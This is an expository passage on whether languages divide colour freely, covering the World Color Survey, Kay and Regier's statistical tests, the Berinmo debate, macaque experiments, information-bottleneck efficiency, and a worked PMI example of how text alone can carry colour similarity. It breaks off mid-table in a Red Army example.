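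As Briscoe recounts, Rosch Heider's 1972 study with Donald Olivier compared the pattern of colour names in English and Dani with the pattern of confusions in memory, and found no sign that the differences in naming carried over to memory. The Dani also remembered good examples of English red, green and blue better than colours that English speakers find hard to name. Dani has no separate word for red, so a word cannot be the reason its speakers remember a good red more easily.

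Saussure assumed that thought is shapeless until a language divides it. If the Dani results are right, he was wrong about colour, because some colours stand out even to people who have no names for them. But later work with two other peoples, the Berinmo and the Himba, did not find the same advantage in memory, so the Dani results are weak evidence on their own.

### A larger survey

Berlin and Kay's sample drew criticism at once. It was small, and 17 of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialised societies. For most languages they had tested only one speaker, and all the speakers were found in the San Francisco Bay Area and also spoke English. Their agreement might therefore reflect only their shared knowledge of English. Even if it does not, agreement among industrial languages could have spread with industry, along with paints and dyes.

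Kay, Berlin and their colleagues began the World Color Survey in 1976 to meet these objections. Linguist-missionaries from SIL International went through 330 colour chips with speakers where each language was spoken, collecting colour names and the best examples of each. The survey covers 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, with an average of 24 speakers interviewed per language. Fieldworkers were asked to find people who spoke only the local language where possible.

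The survey's coverage is uneven. Kay and Regier list 30 speakers of Apinaye, in Brazil, but only six of Amarakaeri, in Peru. A few of the languages also draw heavily on European ones. Kriol, in Australia, is a creole with a largely English vocabulary, and Chavacano, in the Philippines, is a creole with a largely Spanish vocabulary. Still, borrowing from English or Spanish explains the survey's results as a whole poorly. Most of the languages use one term for green and blue, and almost all lack terms for pink and orange. Speakers who had copied their categories from English would have copied those distinctions too.

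### How much agreement would chance produce?

For three decades, researchers judged the agreement mostly by eye, and people readily see clusters in randomly scattered points. John Lucy, in a criticism that Kay and Cook quote, argued further that the procedure guarantees the discovery of universals, because the investigator decides which colour a category counts as. For example, someone who expects a category of green will record a word that covers both green and blue as an instance of it.

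Kay and Regier removed that decision in 2003. They turned each colour term into a single point in CIELAB. For each speaker they averaged the coordinates of all the chips that the speaker gave a certain name, then averaged these centres over the speakers of the language, and finally moved the result to the most similar chip on the chart. Nobody had to say whether the term meant green. For every term $c$ of every language $l$, they then found the closest term $c^*$ in each other language $l^*$, and added up all the distances:

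$$D = \sum_{l,\,l^*}\ \sum_{c \in l}\ \min_{c^* \in l^*} \mathrm{distance}(c, c^*)$$

If $D$ is low, the terms of each language lie close to terms of the others.

A low value means little without a standard of comparison. Comparing the languages with randomly scattered points would have made the test too easy. The words of a real language spread out, because two words for nearly the same shades would be redundant, and any two well-spread sets of words will agree to some degree. Kay and Regier wanted to know whether languages agree more than this general tendency to spread out would predict.

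So they kept each language's system whole and turned it. They rotated all the terms of a language around CIELAB's lightness axis by the same random angle $\theta$, choosing a new angle for each language:

$$(L^*,\ a^*,\ b^*) \ \rightarrow\ (L^*,\ a^*\cos\theta - b^*\sin\theta,\ a^*\sin\theta + b^*\cos\theta)$$

Suppose a language has terms at hue angles of 30°, 90° and 260°, roughly red, yellow and blue. Rotating them by 60° moves them to 90°, 150° and 320°, roughly yellow, green and purple. The invented language has the same number of terms as the real one, with the same lightness and the same distances between them, but different hues. Kay and Regier made 1,000 imaginary surveys, each by rotating the terms of all 110 languages in this way.

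The real survey had a lower $D$ than any of the 1,000 imaginary ones. This is evidence against free partition, which predicts surveys like the imaginary ones for hue, where each language has a sensible system but its position around the hue circle is wherever its speakers happened to settle. The result is also evidence against the idea that categories are purely differential. Rotation preserves the distances among a language's own terms, apart from small shifts when the points go back onto the chart. Someone who described each language only by those distances could not tell the real survey from an imaginary one, and would miss what the languages have in common.

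A second test compared the survey with Berlin and Kay's 20 languages. The real distances were again smaller than those in all 1,000 rotated versions. The result stayed significant when Kay and Regier left out Ibibio, Pomo and Tzeltal, the three unwritten languages in the older sample, so industrialisation cannot fully explain the similarity.

Rotation does not change lightness, so the tests cannot show whether languages agree on light and dark more than chance allows. Kay and Regier also did not correct for shared ancestry. Related languages may have inherited similar terms, and rotating each language by a different angle removes this similarity along with any other, so the real survey looks more unusual than it is. This affects the comparison with the older sample less, because most of the survey's languages in New Guinea and South America have no known relatives in that sample.

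Languages agree on where colour categories are centred more than chance would predict, but this agreement is a strong tendency with a lot of spread. Kay and Regier counted how many individual speakers' category centres fell on each chip. The eleven chips at the centres of the English basic terms had 153.3 each on average, and the other 319 had 61.4. The eleven chips thus had two and a half times as many centres each, but by these figures they held only about 8 per cent of all the centres (on 3 per cent of the chart). Many of the rest presumably fell on chips nearby.

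### Fixed centres and movable edges

The survey has a peak that English lacks, between English green and English blue, where one would expect the centre of a word that covers both. Its peaks near red and yellow also lie a little away from the English centres. Kay and Regier attribute these shifts to English having the words *pink* and *orange*, which the other languages mostly lack. When the word for red also covers pink, its centre moves towards pink, and the centre of yellow moves towards orange for the same reason.

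This is relational identity, and it appears in data from researchers thought to oppose the idea. The same shift appears in the average across a hundred languages, so it is better evidence than Hjelmslev's comparison of English and Welsh. It doesn't prove that the neighbours cause the shift, but no other explanation is obvious.

Terry Regier, Kay and Richard Cook reported in 2005 that the chips people choose as the best examples of colour terms cluster more tightly across languages than the centres of the terms' extents do. If speakers first drew a boundary by convention and then picked the centre as the best example, the best examples could cluster only as tightly as the centres. Languages seem instead to share certain reference points and differ in how far each word extends from them. Later work supports this, with some qualifications. The best examples differ slightly between languages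 that have words for red, yellow, green and blue, but Kay and Cook report that they differ much more between speakers of the same language.

That last fact is a difficulty for Saussure's view that a term's value belongs to a system the whole community shares. In 2009 Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown sorted the survey's speakers by how they named the chips, without regard to language, and found about four recurring patterns. Most languages contained speakers of more than one pattern. A speaker may therefore divide colour differently from someone in the same village and much like someone on another continent.

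### Do the chips measure meaning?

Better statistics can't answer the complaint that the chart builds in a Western idea of colour. Barbara Saunders and Jaap van Brakel made this complaint in a 1997 article, which argued that there are no nontrivial constraints on colour categorisation. According to Dedrick, they and others accused Berlin and Kay of Eurocentrism for deciding what a colour term is before finding out how people in each culture use their words. Berlin and Kay took hue and lightness as the dimensions that matter, prepared chips that vary in little else, and discarded words that also describe other qualities.

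The standard example is Hanunóo, a language spoken in the Philippines. The anthropologist Harold Conklin argued in 1955 that its colour terms distinguish light from dark, wet from dry, and fast colours from faded ones. McIntyre cites Lucy's gloss of the term *(ma)rara'*, which covers both redness and dryness. He adds that Scottish Gaelic has two words that translate as "red", *dearg* and *ruadh*, but *ruadh* is used for hair. English also has a colour word for hair, *blond*, which Berlin and Kay's criteria exclude because of its restricted use.

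Paul Kay later found that Hanunóo fits the universal pattern. His finding and Conklin's can both be true. The colour chips are all dry, so a survey that uses them can only show that a word for red and dry things is used more for red than for other colours. In a garden, the same speaker may choose between words by how fresh a plant is. The survey therefore shows which colours people apply a word to when they have only colour to judge by. Dedrick similarly points out that the tradition as a whole has described in detail what colour words refer to but given little attention to what a speaker must know to use them.

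The linguist Anna Wierzbicka presses the objection hardest. In *Why there are no ‘colour universals’ in language and thought* (2008), she notes that many languages have no word for "colour", so their speakers cannot ask what colour something is. She accepts that these people see colours but denies that they have a concept of colour in which a linguist could find universals. In *There are no “color universals” but there are universals of visual semantics* (2005), she uses evidence from Australian languages, Polish and Russian to argue that the universals lie instead in how people describe what they see, so she is not claiming that languages divide colour freely.

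Her argument works well against the claim that everyone has the concepts red, green and blue in the English sense, but less well against the survey's results. The survey includes Warlpiri and three other Australian Aboriginal languages, and the names their speakers gave the chips are part of the pattern, whatever they took the chips to be samples of. A person can sort things consistently without a word for how they differ. English speakers, for example, distinguish *sour* from *bitter* even if they never call these tastes.

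Other critics doubt that every language has a set of basic colour terms. Levinson argues this from a language of Papua New Guinea in *Yeli Dnye and the Theory of Basic Color Terms*. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) give the doubt some support in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*. They report that speakers of Hadza, the language of a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania, left many of the colour chips unnamed and agreed little on the names of most others. But across individuals, the researchers found the familiar categories in an early form. That is hard to explain if each community invents its categories and hands them down, since the Hadza have hardly agreed on any.

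Debi Roberson and Richard Hanley argued in 2009 that chips as vivid as these may exaggerate the similarity between languages, and no one has fully answered this objection.

### The Berinmo boundary

The most discussed counterexample is Berinmo, another language of Papua New Guinea. In *Color categories are not universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) set out to repeat Rosch Heider's Dani studies with Berinmo speakers. The language has five basic colour terms. According to Dedrick, all five also refer to objects: the red term is the name of a berry, and two others distinguish edible leaves from inedible ones. The term *nol* covers both green and blue, and elsewhere the boundaries between terms do not match the English ones.

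Roberson and her colleagues found no sign that Berinmo speakers remember the English categories better than their own. They also ran memory tasks in which a person sees a colour and must later pick it out from alternatives. Berinmo speakers did better when the alternatives lay on opposite sides of a Berinmo boundary, but not when they lay on opposite sides of an English one. English speakers showed the reverse. If green and blue were natural categories that everyone has before learning any words, the boundary between them should have helped Berinmo speakers too. A comparison of English with Tarahumara, a Mexican language, gave similar results.

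Kay and Regier (2007), in *Color naming universals*, reply that the relativists have confused the question of whether colour naming is mostly a matter of local convention with the question of whether people who name colours differently also think about them differently. The memory results answer only the second question. A boundary that affects memory may still have been set by something other than convention.

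Berinmo is less of an exception than it seemed. Its five-term system, with one word for green and blue, is what the sequence predicts, and the best example of that word, *nol*, lies in English green. When Kay and Regier compared Berinmo with the survey data, it fitted the general pattern. But Kay and Cook add that a small number of other languages, which nobody had put forward as counterexamples, do violate the pattern. The critics were therefore right that exceptions exist, though Berinmo does not seem to be one.

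By this point the two sides had less to disagree about than their titles suggest. Roberson and her colleagues themselves accept that every language groups similar colours together. No language, they say, has a word for yellow and blue that leaves out the green between them. This already rules out most conceivable divisions, though it leaves a great many. On a ring of 40 hues, five words that each cover an unbroken stretch need five boundaries, and there are

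$$\binom{40}{5} = 658{,}008$$

ways to place them. If grouping by similarity were the only constraint, languages could use any of these divisions, and rotating a system would make it no less likely. Kay and Regier's tests count against that loose form of free partition too.

Jraissati (2014), in *Proving universalism wrong does not prove relativism right*, warns against treating the dispute as having only two possible outcomes. Refuting either side does not establish the other. Free partition fails as a claim about colour, because unrelated languages centre their categories on some hues far more often than they would if the choice were free. This does not show that the categories are innate or that the eye alone produces them. Languages still have anything from two to about twelve basic terms and draw boundaries in different places, and, as *Color categories* notes, the less basic words vary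 far more. The evidence does not affect the claim that labels are arbitrary. Colour words can also still get their identity from their relations to one another, though a word's neighbours influence how far it extends more than where its best example lies.

### Sahlins's answer

A structuralist can accept all of this, as the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins did early on. His *Colors and Cultures* (1976) begins by placing Berlin and Kay's book among the most remarkable discoveries of anthropological science. Sahlins accepts that basic terms are limited in number and appear in a regular order, but he disputes that these facts explain what colours mean. In his view, perception supplies a set of contrasts, and each culture uses them to form its own oppositions.

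Red, for example, means stop at a traffic light, where it contrasts with green, and a loss in a set of accounts, where it contrasts with black. The shade can be identical in both, and nothing about human vision gives it these different meanings. Surveys in which people name colour chips don't reveal either meaning, so their results cannot refute Sahlins.

This answer changes what value applies to. For Saussure, the contrasts between words determined the ideas themselves, including how far each one extends, whereas for Sahlins they determine what people do with distinctions that perception has already made easy. This keeps structuralism as a theory of what colours stand for, but gives up the claim that a colour category has no content apart from its contrasts. Traffic engineers could agree to swap the meanings of red and green, but no agreement could make two neighbouring shades of red as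 easy for drivers to tell apart as red and green.

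## What limits the ways in which colour is divided?

Unrelated languages tend to centre their colour categories on the same hues. This could be due to their speakers' visual system, the coloured things around them, or their need to be understood. Researchers looked first to the visual system, because it is much the same in everyone with normal vision.

### Opponent colours

A colour can look both reddish and yellowish, as orange does, but no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that this is because vision registers colour in opposed pairs, red against green and yellow against blue, whose members cancel each other. If vision works with these four hues, that would help explain why many languages have words centred on them. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues,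 2024) traces the idea that people are born with concepts of these four colours back about 150 years.

This explanation has lost much of its appeal. Some cells in the retina respond to the difference between signals from different colour receptors, but the colours that isolate these responses are not Hering's four. One kind of cell responds in opposite ways to a pinkish red and a blue-green, another to violet and a yellowish green. Garside and colleagues therefore treat categories centred on the four basic hues and categories set by the retinal cells as rival predictions. Hering's pairs also don't explain *brown* or *pink*. If green and blue were equally basic to vision, it would be odd that so many languages use one word for both.

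In any case, opposed pairs would not by themselves determine where category boundaries fall. *Misconceptions about colour categories* stresses that colour perception is continuous, since people see gradual changes within a category as well as across its edge. Many experimenters have reported that two colours look more different when a category boundary runs between them, but many others have not. The paper attributes much of this conflict to the choice of colours. If a blue and a purple differ more than two blues do, people will find them easier to tell apart whatever words they know.

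### An uneven colour space

Colour vision can favour some divisions of colour even if it contains no boundaries. In 2007 Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed that a good division puts similar colours in the same category and dissimilar colours in different ones. If colours formed a perfect sphere, this principle would favour no particular hue, because rotating a good division by any angle would leave it just as good. But the survey's chips lie unevenly in CIELAB. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and lie far from the grey axis, while the most vivid blues are darker. This unevenness makes some places better than others for a boundary.

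To test this, Regier, Kay and Khetarpal took each language's map of the colour chart and moved all its names sideways by the same number of columns, much as Kay and Regier had rotated whole systems in 2003. In general, the real systems fitted the uneven space better than the altered ones. Because this test compares each language separately with the colour space, rather than with other languages as the 2003 test did, it also suggests why languages agree. Languages that have never been in contact can arrive at similar divisions because they are dividing the same uneven space.

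The eye may not be the only cause of that shape. Because the chart shows only the most vivid chips, its bulges also reflect which vivid surfaces are possible. With another selection of colours, such as the dull ones that make up most of a landscape, the best boundaries might be elsewhere.

### Infants and monkeys

If vision alone produced colour categories, infants should have them before they learn language. Experimenters can test this without asking for names, because infants pay more attention to a colour change that crosses a category boundary than to one within a category. In 2017 Alice Skelton and her colleagues reported that infants distinguish red, yellow, green, blue and purple in this way. These distinctions resembled ones that many languages make and were related to the retina's opposed signals.

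Garside and colleagues object that the infants in such experiments were at least several months old and had already had considerable contact with their culture. This is a fair objection to calling the categories innate, but it does less to show that they come from language. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* mentions that children find colour words hard to learn. An infant of a few months is unlikely to have learned the boundaries from speech, but has spent those months looking at coloured things.

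Macaque monkeys have nearly the same colour vision as humans but no language. Garside and colleagues showed four of them a coloured disc, removed it, and after a short delay offered four colours to choose from, rewarding them only for looking at the exact match. The researchers were mainly interested in the errors, because if a monkey has a category, its wrong choices should lean towards the category's centre, much as someone who remembers a shade only as "blue" tends to pick a typical blue. The 64 colours came from CIELUV, a colour space with the same purpose as CIELAB, and the monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

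At first the monkeys seemed to share two categories, one centred on a peach colour and one on teal. English-speaking adults show four in this kind of task. But the researchers then simulated an animal with no categories and a colour space less uniform than it is supposed to be, and its errors were biased in the same way. Where the colours on offer look more alike than their coordinates indicate, more of them resemble the right answer, so wrong choices are more common on that side.

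If an animal has a colour category, it should mistake an outlying colour for a central one more often than the reverse, whereas an uneven colour space should produce both mistakes equally often. The monkeys' average pattern of errors fitted an uneven space better. One of the four monkeys had a category of its own, but they had none in common. Garside and colleagues conclude that shared colour categories depend on language or some similar cognitive mechanism.

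Their result also casts doubt on earlier reports of colour categories in animals. They point out that a previous macaque study had made comparisons across human category boundaries easier than comparisons within a category. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes a classic experiment in which pigeons learned three colours and then matched new colours to them. The pigeons switched from one match to the next at much the same hues even after training on different colours. An uneven colour space might produce such switching points without any categories.

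*Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that the four human categories in this task, pink, orange, green and blue, don't match the World Color Survey. Garside and colleagues suggest this may be because their colours all have the same lightness and vividness, which leaves out any good red or yellow. So the task may not measure quite the same thing as naming, which complicates the comparison with humans. Still, the monkey results are good evidence that an eye like ours does not produce a common set of categories by itself.

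### Things worth talking about

The monkeys in that experiment had no particular reason to care about one colour more than another. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) gave two monkeys such a reason by teaching them, over nine years, the colours and shapes of twelve objects, in six hues at two levels of brightness. In a matching task unrelated to the objects, each monkey then showed between four and six category-like biases, while untrained animals showed two.

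If this holds up, shared experience of important objects could produce shared categories without any words. But the evidence so far is a conference abstract about two animals, whose biases were not in quite the same places. Feibes and colleagues also found these biases using the type of analysis that had misled researchers before. When they applied the stricter analysis, which tries to separate categories from an uneven colour space, the results were inconclusive.

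How useful a colour is to people depends partly on what they talk about. Ted Gibson, Bevil Conway and colleagues argued in 2017 that colour naming reflects colour use. They took a large set of photographs and measured how often each colour appeared in objects and in backgrounds. Objects tended to be warm colours, such as reds and yellows, while backgrounds tended to be cool. They assumed that people talk about objects more than backgrounds, and found that languages generally convey warm colours more precisely than cool ones. This might be one reason so many languages have a single word for green and blue, the colours of grass, water and sky.

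On this account, objects constrain categories indirectly. A ripe fruit gives people a reason to tell red from green, but it doesn't determine where red ends. The argument therefore already depends on communication, and it leaves open how many words a language should have for the colours its speakers need to talk about.

### The information bottleneck

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) combines perception, need and communication in one calculation. It uses the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues introduced in 1999 for compressing information while keeping the part that matters.

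A speaker wants to tell a listener about a colour. She has only a rough idea of it, so her meaning $m$ is a probability distribution over colours, highest at one chip and lower at colours further from it in CIELAB. She picks a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$. The listener knows her habits, so when he hears $w$, he averages all the meanings she might have had, weighted by how likely each one is given $w$. This average is his own distribution over colours, $\hat m_w$.

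The complexity of the vocabulary is the amount of information about the speaker's meaning that goes into her choice of word. If $p(m)$ is how often people need to express a meaning and $q(w)$ is how often the word occurs overall, this is

$$I(M;W) = \sum_{m,w} p(m)\, q(w \mid m) \log_2 \frac{q(w \mid m)}{q(w)}$$

The accuracy is the amount the listener learns about the colour. Here $p(u)$ is the probability he would give to colour $u$ before hearing anything:

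$$I(W;U) = \sum_{w} q(w) \sum_{u} \hat m_w(u) \log_2 \frac{\hat m_w(u)}{p(u)}$$

Both come out in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A language with one word for every colour has zero complexity and zero accuracy. A language with a separate word for every shade has the most of both. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

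$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth compared with a bit of complexity. A word carries no more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning, so a second word is worth having only if $\beta$ is greater than 1.

In an example with four colours in a row, all needed equally often, each meaning gives its own colour a probability of 0.8 and splits the remaining 0.2 equally among that colour's neighbours. So the meaning for colour 1 is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), and the meaning for colour 2 is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0). Before hearing a word, the listener expects the four colours with probabilities 0.225, 0.275, 0.275 and 0.225.

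Suppose one word covers colours 1 and 2 and another covers 3 and 4. A listener who hears the word for 1 and 2 averages their meanings and gets (0.45, 0.5, 0.05, 0). He has learned

$$0.45 \log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.225} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.275} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.275} \approx 0.76 \text{ bits}$$

The other word is its mirror image and gives the listener the same amount of information. Now suppose one word covers colours 1 and 3 and the other covers 2 and 4. The word for 1 and 3 gives (0.4, 0.15, 0.4, 0.05), which is much closer to what the listener expected before hearing it, so he learns only about 0.31 bits.

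| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 1 | 0.76 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 1 | 0.40 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 | 0.31 |
| A word for each | 2 | 1.17 |

The first bit of complexity adds 0.76 bits of accuracy, and the second adds only 0.41. Among vocabularies that always use the same word for the same colour, a single word is therefore best when $\beta$ is below about 1.3, and a separate word for each colour is best when $\beta$ is above about 2.4. Between those values, the best vocabulary has one word for colours 1 and 2 and another for colours 3 and 4.

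In each of the three two-word vocabularies, every word covers two colours and occurs half the time. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, point out that when each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often people use each word. The shape of the categories affects only the accuracy. The three vocabularies are identical if we describe them only by how their words contrast, since each has two words that exclude each other. One still works better than the others because people see colours 1 and 2 as similar.

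### How well real languages fit

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the calculation to the World Color Survey and to English. For each language, they found the $\beta$ at which it came closest to the theoretical limit. On average, languages fell short of the limit by only 0.18 bits. An earlier measure of efficiency, which counted words and predicted sharp boundaries, left a gap of 0.70 bits. They also compared each language's colour naming system with the ideal one for its $\beta$, on a scale from 0 (the systems match) to 1 (they have nothing in common). The average score was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier measure.

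The best values of $\beta$ were only slightly above 1, averaging 1.03. They can be lower than in the row of four colours because the survey's chips blur into their neighbours much less, relative to the size of a category.

They then repeated the sideways-shift test with 39 altered versions of each language. In 93 per cent of languages, the real system was more efficient than all 39, which would happen by chance in one language out of 40. In the other 7 per cent, the real system was more efficient than most of the altered versions.

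This result might be partly circular, because Zaslavsky and colleagues used the same naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. But when they instead assumed that people need all colours equally often, 98 per cent of languages still did better than all their altered versions, so the advantage of the real hues comes from the colour space. The close match with the ideal systems does depend on the estimate, since the average dissimilarity rose from 0.18 to 0.39 when they assumed equal need.

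An independent estimate of need, based on photographs collected by Gibson and colleagues, worked no better than assuming equal need, with a dissimilarity of 0.40. Zaslavsky and colleagues think the estimate gives too much weight to warm colours and too little to black and white. The poor result counts against the photographs as a measure of need, but not necessarily against the idea that need matters. According to Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, later work found that the frequency of colour words in English text does as well as the estimate from naming data. All these studies assume that people everywhere have the same needs, which is unlikely to be exactly true of, say, herders and fishermen.

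The theory also accounts for fuzzy category edges and colours with no clearly dominant name, which efficient systems have but Berlin and Kay's sequence leaves out. As $\beta$ rises, new categories appear roughly in Berlin and Kay's order, but each begins as a word that only some speakers use for some shades. For $\beta$ between 1.026 and 1.033, for instance, the calculation predicts weak agreement about blue, and several languages in the survey show it.

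The calculation wrongly predicts a yellow category at the very start, before black, white and red. The simplest vocabularies in the survey have words centred on black, white and red and no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues trace the error to how the vivid yellow chips stick out in CIELAB, so it may come partly from the chart. They also suggest that the simplest languages may be reasonably efficient without being optimal.

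The formula also works outside colour. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) applied it to Dutch and French names for bottles, jars and other containers. No standard similarity space exists for containers, so they used data on how Dutch speakers had sorted photographs of them into piles. Both languages were closer to the limit than any of 10,000 scrambled versions. For containers as for colour, the pressure to communicate can produce categories only when combined with information about which things are alike.

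### Learning or communication?

Nobody plans a colour vocabulary, so calculating what is efficient doesn't explain how languages became efficient. Part of the answer may be that children learn their words from people who once learned them too. Psychologists imitate this with iterated learning, in which one person learns a set of names from examples and then names some colours, the next person learns from those answers, and so on. If learners tend to make the same kinds of mistake, those mistakes gradually shift the vocabulary in the same direction.

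Jing Xu and colleagues ran such chains in 2013, starting from random colour vocabularies. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) write in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* that the chains eventually produced systems similar to those in the World Color Survey. No one had shown the learners a natural system, so the resemblance must have come from something they brought with them. That could be the way they saw the colours, or it could be their own language, since anyone old enough to take part already has colour words.

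Researchers disagree about what the learners contributed. In 2015 Alexandra Carstensen and colleagues reanalysed the chains and found that the vocabularies had become more informative as well as more natural-looking. Jon Carr and colleagues replied in 2020, using a mathematical model and further experiments, that learning makes systems simpler but not, by itself, more informative. For example, a learner who merges two words makes the vocabulary easier for the next learner to learn but no more informative to a listener.

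Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argued in the same year that ease of learning explains a good deal about how colour is divided. Human colour categories are mostly convex, meaning that if two shades belong to a category, so do all the shades on a straight line between them. They generated artificial colour systems and trained neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers, to sort points in CIELAB into the categories. The more convex the system was, the more accurately the networks sorted colours they had not seen.

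To compare the explanations, Carlsson and colleagues built a simulation that let them switch learning and communication on and off. Each generation has a speaker and a listener, both small neural networks. The speaker first learns from 300 colour-name pairs produced by the previous generation's speaker. Then the two play a game in which the speaker names a chip, the listener picks a chip in response, and both get a larger reward the closer the two chips are in CIELAB. After the game, the speaker produces the colour-name pairs for the next generation.

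When the simulations included both learning and communication, the resulting languages were close to the theoretical limit. They also resembled real languages more than randomly generated efficient systems did. Even when the networks could use 100 words, their languages settled within the range of complexity found in the survey. Learning alone and communication alone gave less clear results.

Another simulation suggests why communication between two partners may not be enough to keep colour categories convex. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first taught networks English colour words from human data, then had them play a game of picking out one colour among three. Pairs of networks communicated successfully, but their categories became scattered and far from convex. The categories were more convex when a speaker communicated with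 5 or 30 listeners, perhaps because an odd convention is harder to maintain with more partners.

These simulations show less about the origin of human categories than they seem to, because their makers built in human colour vision. Carlsson and colleagues' networks receive colours as CIELAB coordinates and earn rewards based on CIELAB distance, and each chip appears with a frequency estimated from real naming data. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call most explanations of this type "how-possibly" explanations. Such explanations show that general pressures could have produced the pattern without people being born with the categories, but not that those pressures actually did.

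### How much freedom is left

A colour vocabulary can be close to the limit of efficiency without resembling that of a human language. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial vocabularies with three to ten words each. For each word, they picked a colour chip at random as its centre and made the word less likely for colours further from that chip. All 800 vocabularies were highly efficient, and as a group more efficient than the languages in the survey. Yet 38 per cent were unlike any surveyed language, by a threshold that the researchers set from a few clear examples.

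This can be true even though real languages nearly always do better than their altered versions. Shifting a language sideways produces only 39 alternatives, all with the same arrangement of words. A language can do better than all of these while quite different arrangements do just as well as it does.

The artificial vocabularies were also partly constrained, since every word in them covers a compact, roundish region of CIELAB and so groups colours that look alike. Zaslavsky and colleagues had earlier generated 1,800 vocabularies whose categories were stretched in random directions, and these fell short of the limit by 0.33 bits on average, clearly more than real languages do. Grouping similar colours therefore accounts for much of a vocabulary's efficiency, and among vocabularies that do this, a requirement to be efficient rules out far fewer.

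Languages can therefore divide colour freely only within limits. Perception and the need to communicate together exclude the great majority of conceivable divisions, but they leave many workable systems, and history and convention can lead languages to different ones. Some of the remaining preference for certain hues may come from learning, the objects people care about, or shared ancestry, but no study has yet measured all of these together.

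Efficiency restricted which colour systems speakers of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, could move to, but it did not require them to move. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that researchers compared the language's colour words at two points 40 years apart. Speakers had added more and finer terms in that time, and the language was close to the limit of efficiency at both points.

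## How can words alone carry the structure of colour?

Perception and communication limit colour categories, but those limits can affect a text-only model only through what people write. Someone who sees a ripe tomato and finds its colour worth mentioning writes *red* near *tomato* and *ripe*, and other people do the same with bricks, blood and foxes. Together their sentences record which things people call red, even though none of the writers is trying to explain the word.

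Similarity between colours gets into text in much the same way, without anyone having to write that red is like orange. Many kinds of thing come in neighbouring colours, such as flames, autumn leaves and sunsets, which range from red through orange to yellow and are rarely green. People also disagree about shades near a boundary, so one writer calls a brick red and another calls the same sort of brick orange. Both patterns put *red* and *orange* beside the same nouns. Grammar adds some evidence too. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, points out that English speakers can describe a green as bluish but can't describe a yellow that way, because green separates yellow from blue in the spectrum.

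### Counting neighbours

Linguists usually credit the distributional hypothesis to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth. Harris argued in 1954 that the more two words differ in meaning, the more they differ in the contexts where they occur. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Harris was a structuralist, and his method suits the differential view because it compares words only with other words. But the method works just as well if things outside language determine which words occur together.

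Raw counts are a poor guide to company, since a common word occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks brought into dictionary-making in 1990, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

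Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of all counted pairs that consist of $x$ and $y$, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares that contain each word. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often.

Suppose that a small collection of texts contains 320 pairs of a colour word and a nearby noun. The counts are invented.

| | *fire* | *fruit* | *sky* | *grass* | Total |
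|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| *orange* | 20 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| *blue* | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| *green* | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 320 |

For *red* and *fire*, the calculation is

$$\log_2 \frac{40/320}{(80/320)(80/320)} = \log_2 \frac{0.125}{0.0625} = 1$$

All the totals are equal, so every count of 40 gives a PMI of 1, every 20 gives 0 and every 10 gives −1. Each colour word then has a list of four numbers, which is a very small embedding: *red* is (1, 0, −1, −1), *orange* is (0, 1, −1, −1), *blue* is (−1, −1, 1, 0) and *green* is (−1, −1, 0, 1).

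To compare two lists by their cosine, we multiply the matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists. The result runs from −1 for opposite lists to 1 for lists with the same proportions. Each list here has length $\sqrt{3}$, so

$$\cos(\textit{red}, \textit{orange}) = \frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 1}{3} \approx 0.67$$

$$\cos(\textit{red}, \textit{blue}) = \frac{-1 + 0 - 1 + 0}{3} \approx -0.67$$

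*Blue* and *green* also come out at 0.67. A program given only this table would group *red* with *orange* and *blue* with *green*, as most sighted people would, although no cell of the table compares two colours. But *red* is exactly as far from *green* as from *blue*, so the table yields two pairs of colours rather than a colour circle. Finer distinctions need more nouns, and a real collection of texts has thousands of them.

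### The Red Army

People also use *red* for things that aren't red in colour, as in *Red Army*. Suppose we add a history of the Soviet Union to the collection and a column for *army* to the table. *Red* occurs beside *army* 160 times, and the other three colour words occur beside it 10 times each. The other counts stay the same, but all the PMI values change because the totals do.

| Pair | Cosine before | Cosine after |
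|---|---|---|
| *red* and *orange* | 0.67 | −0.12 |
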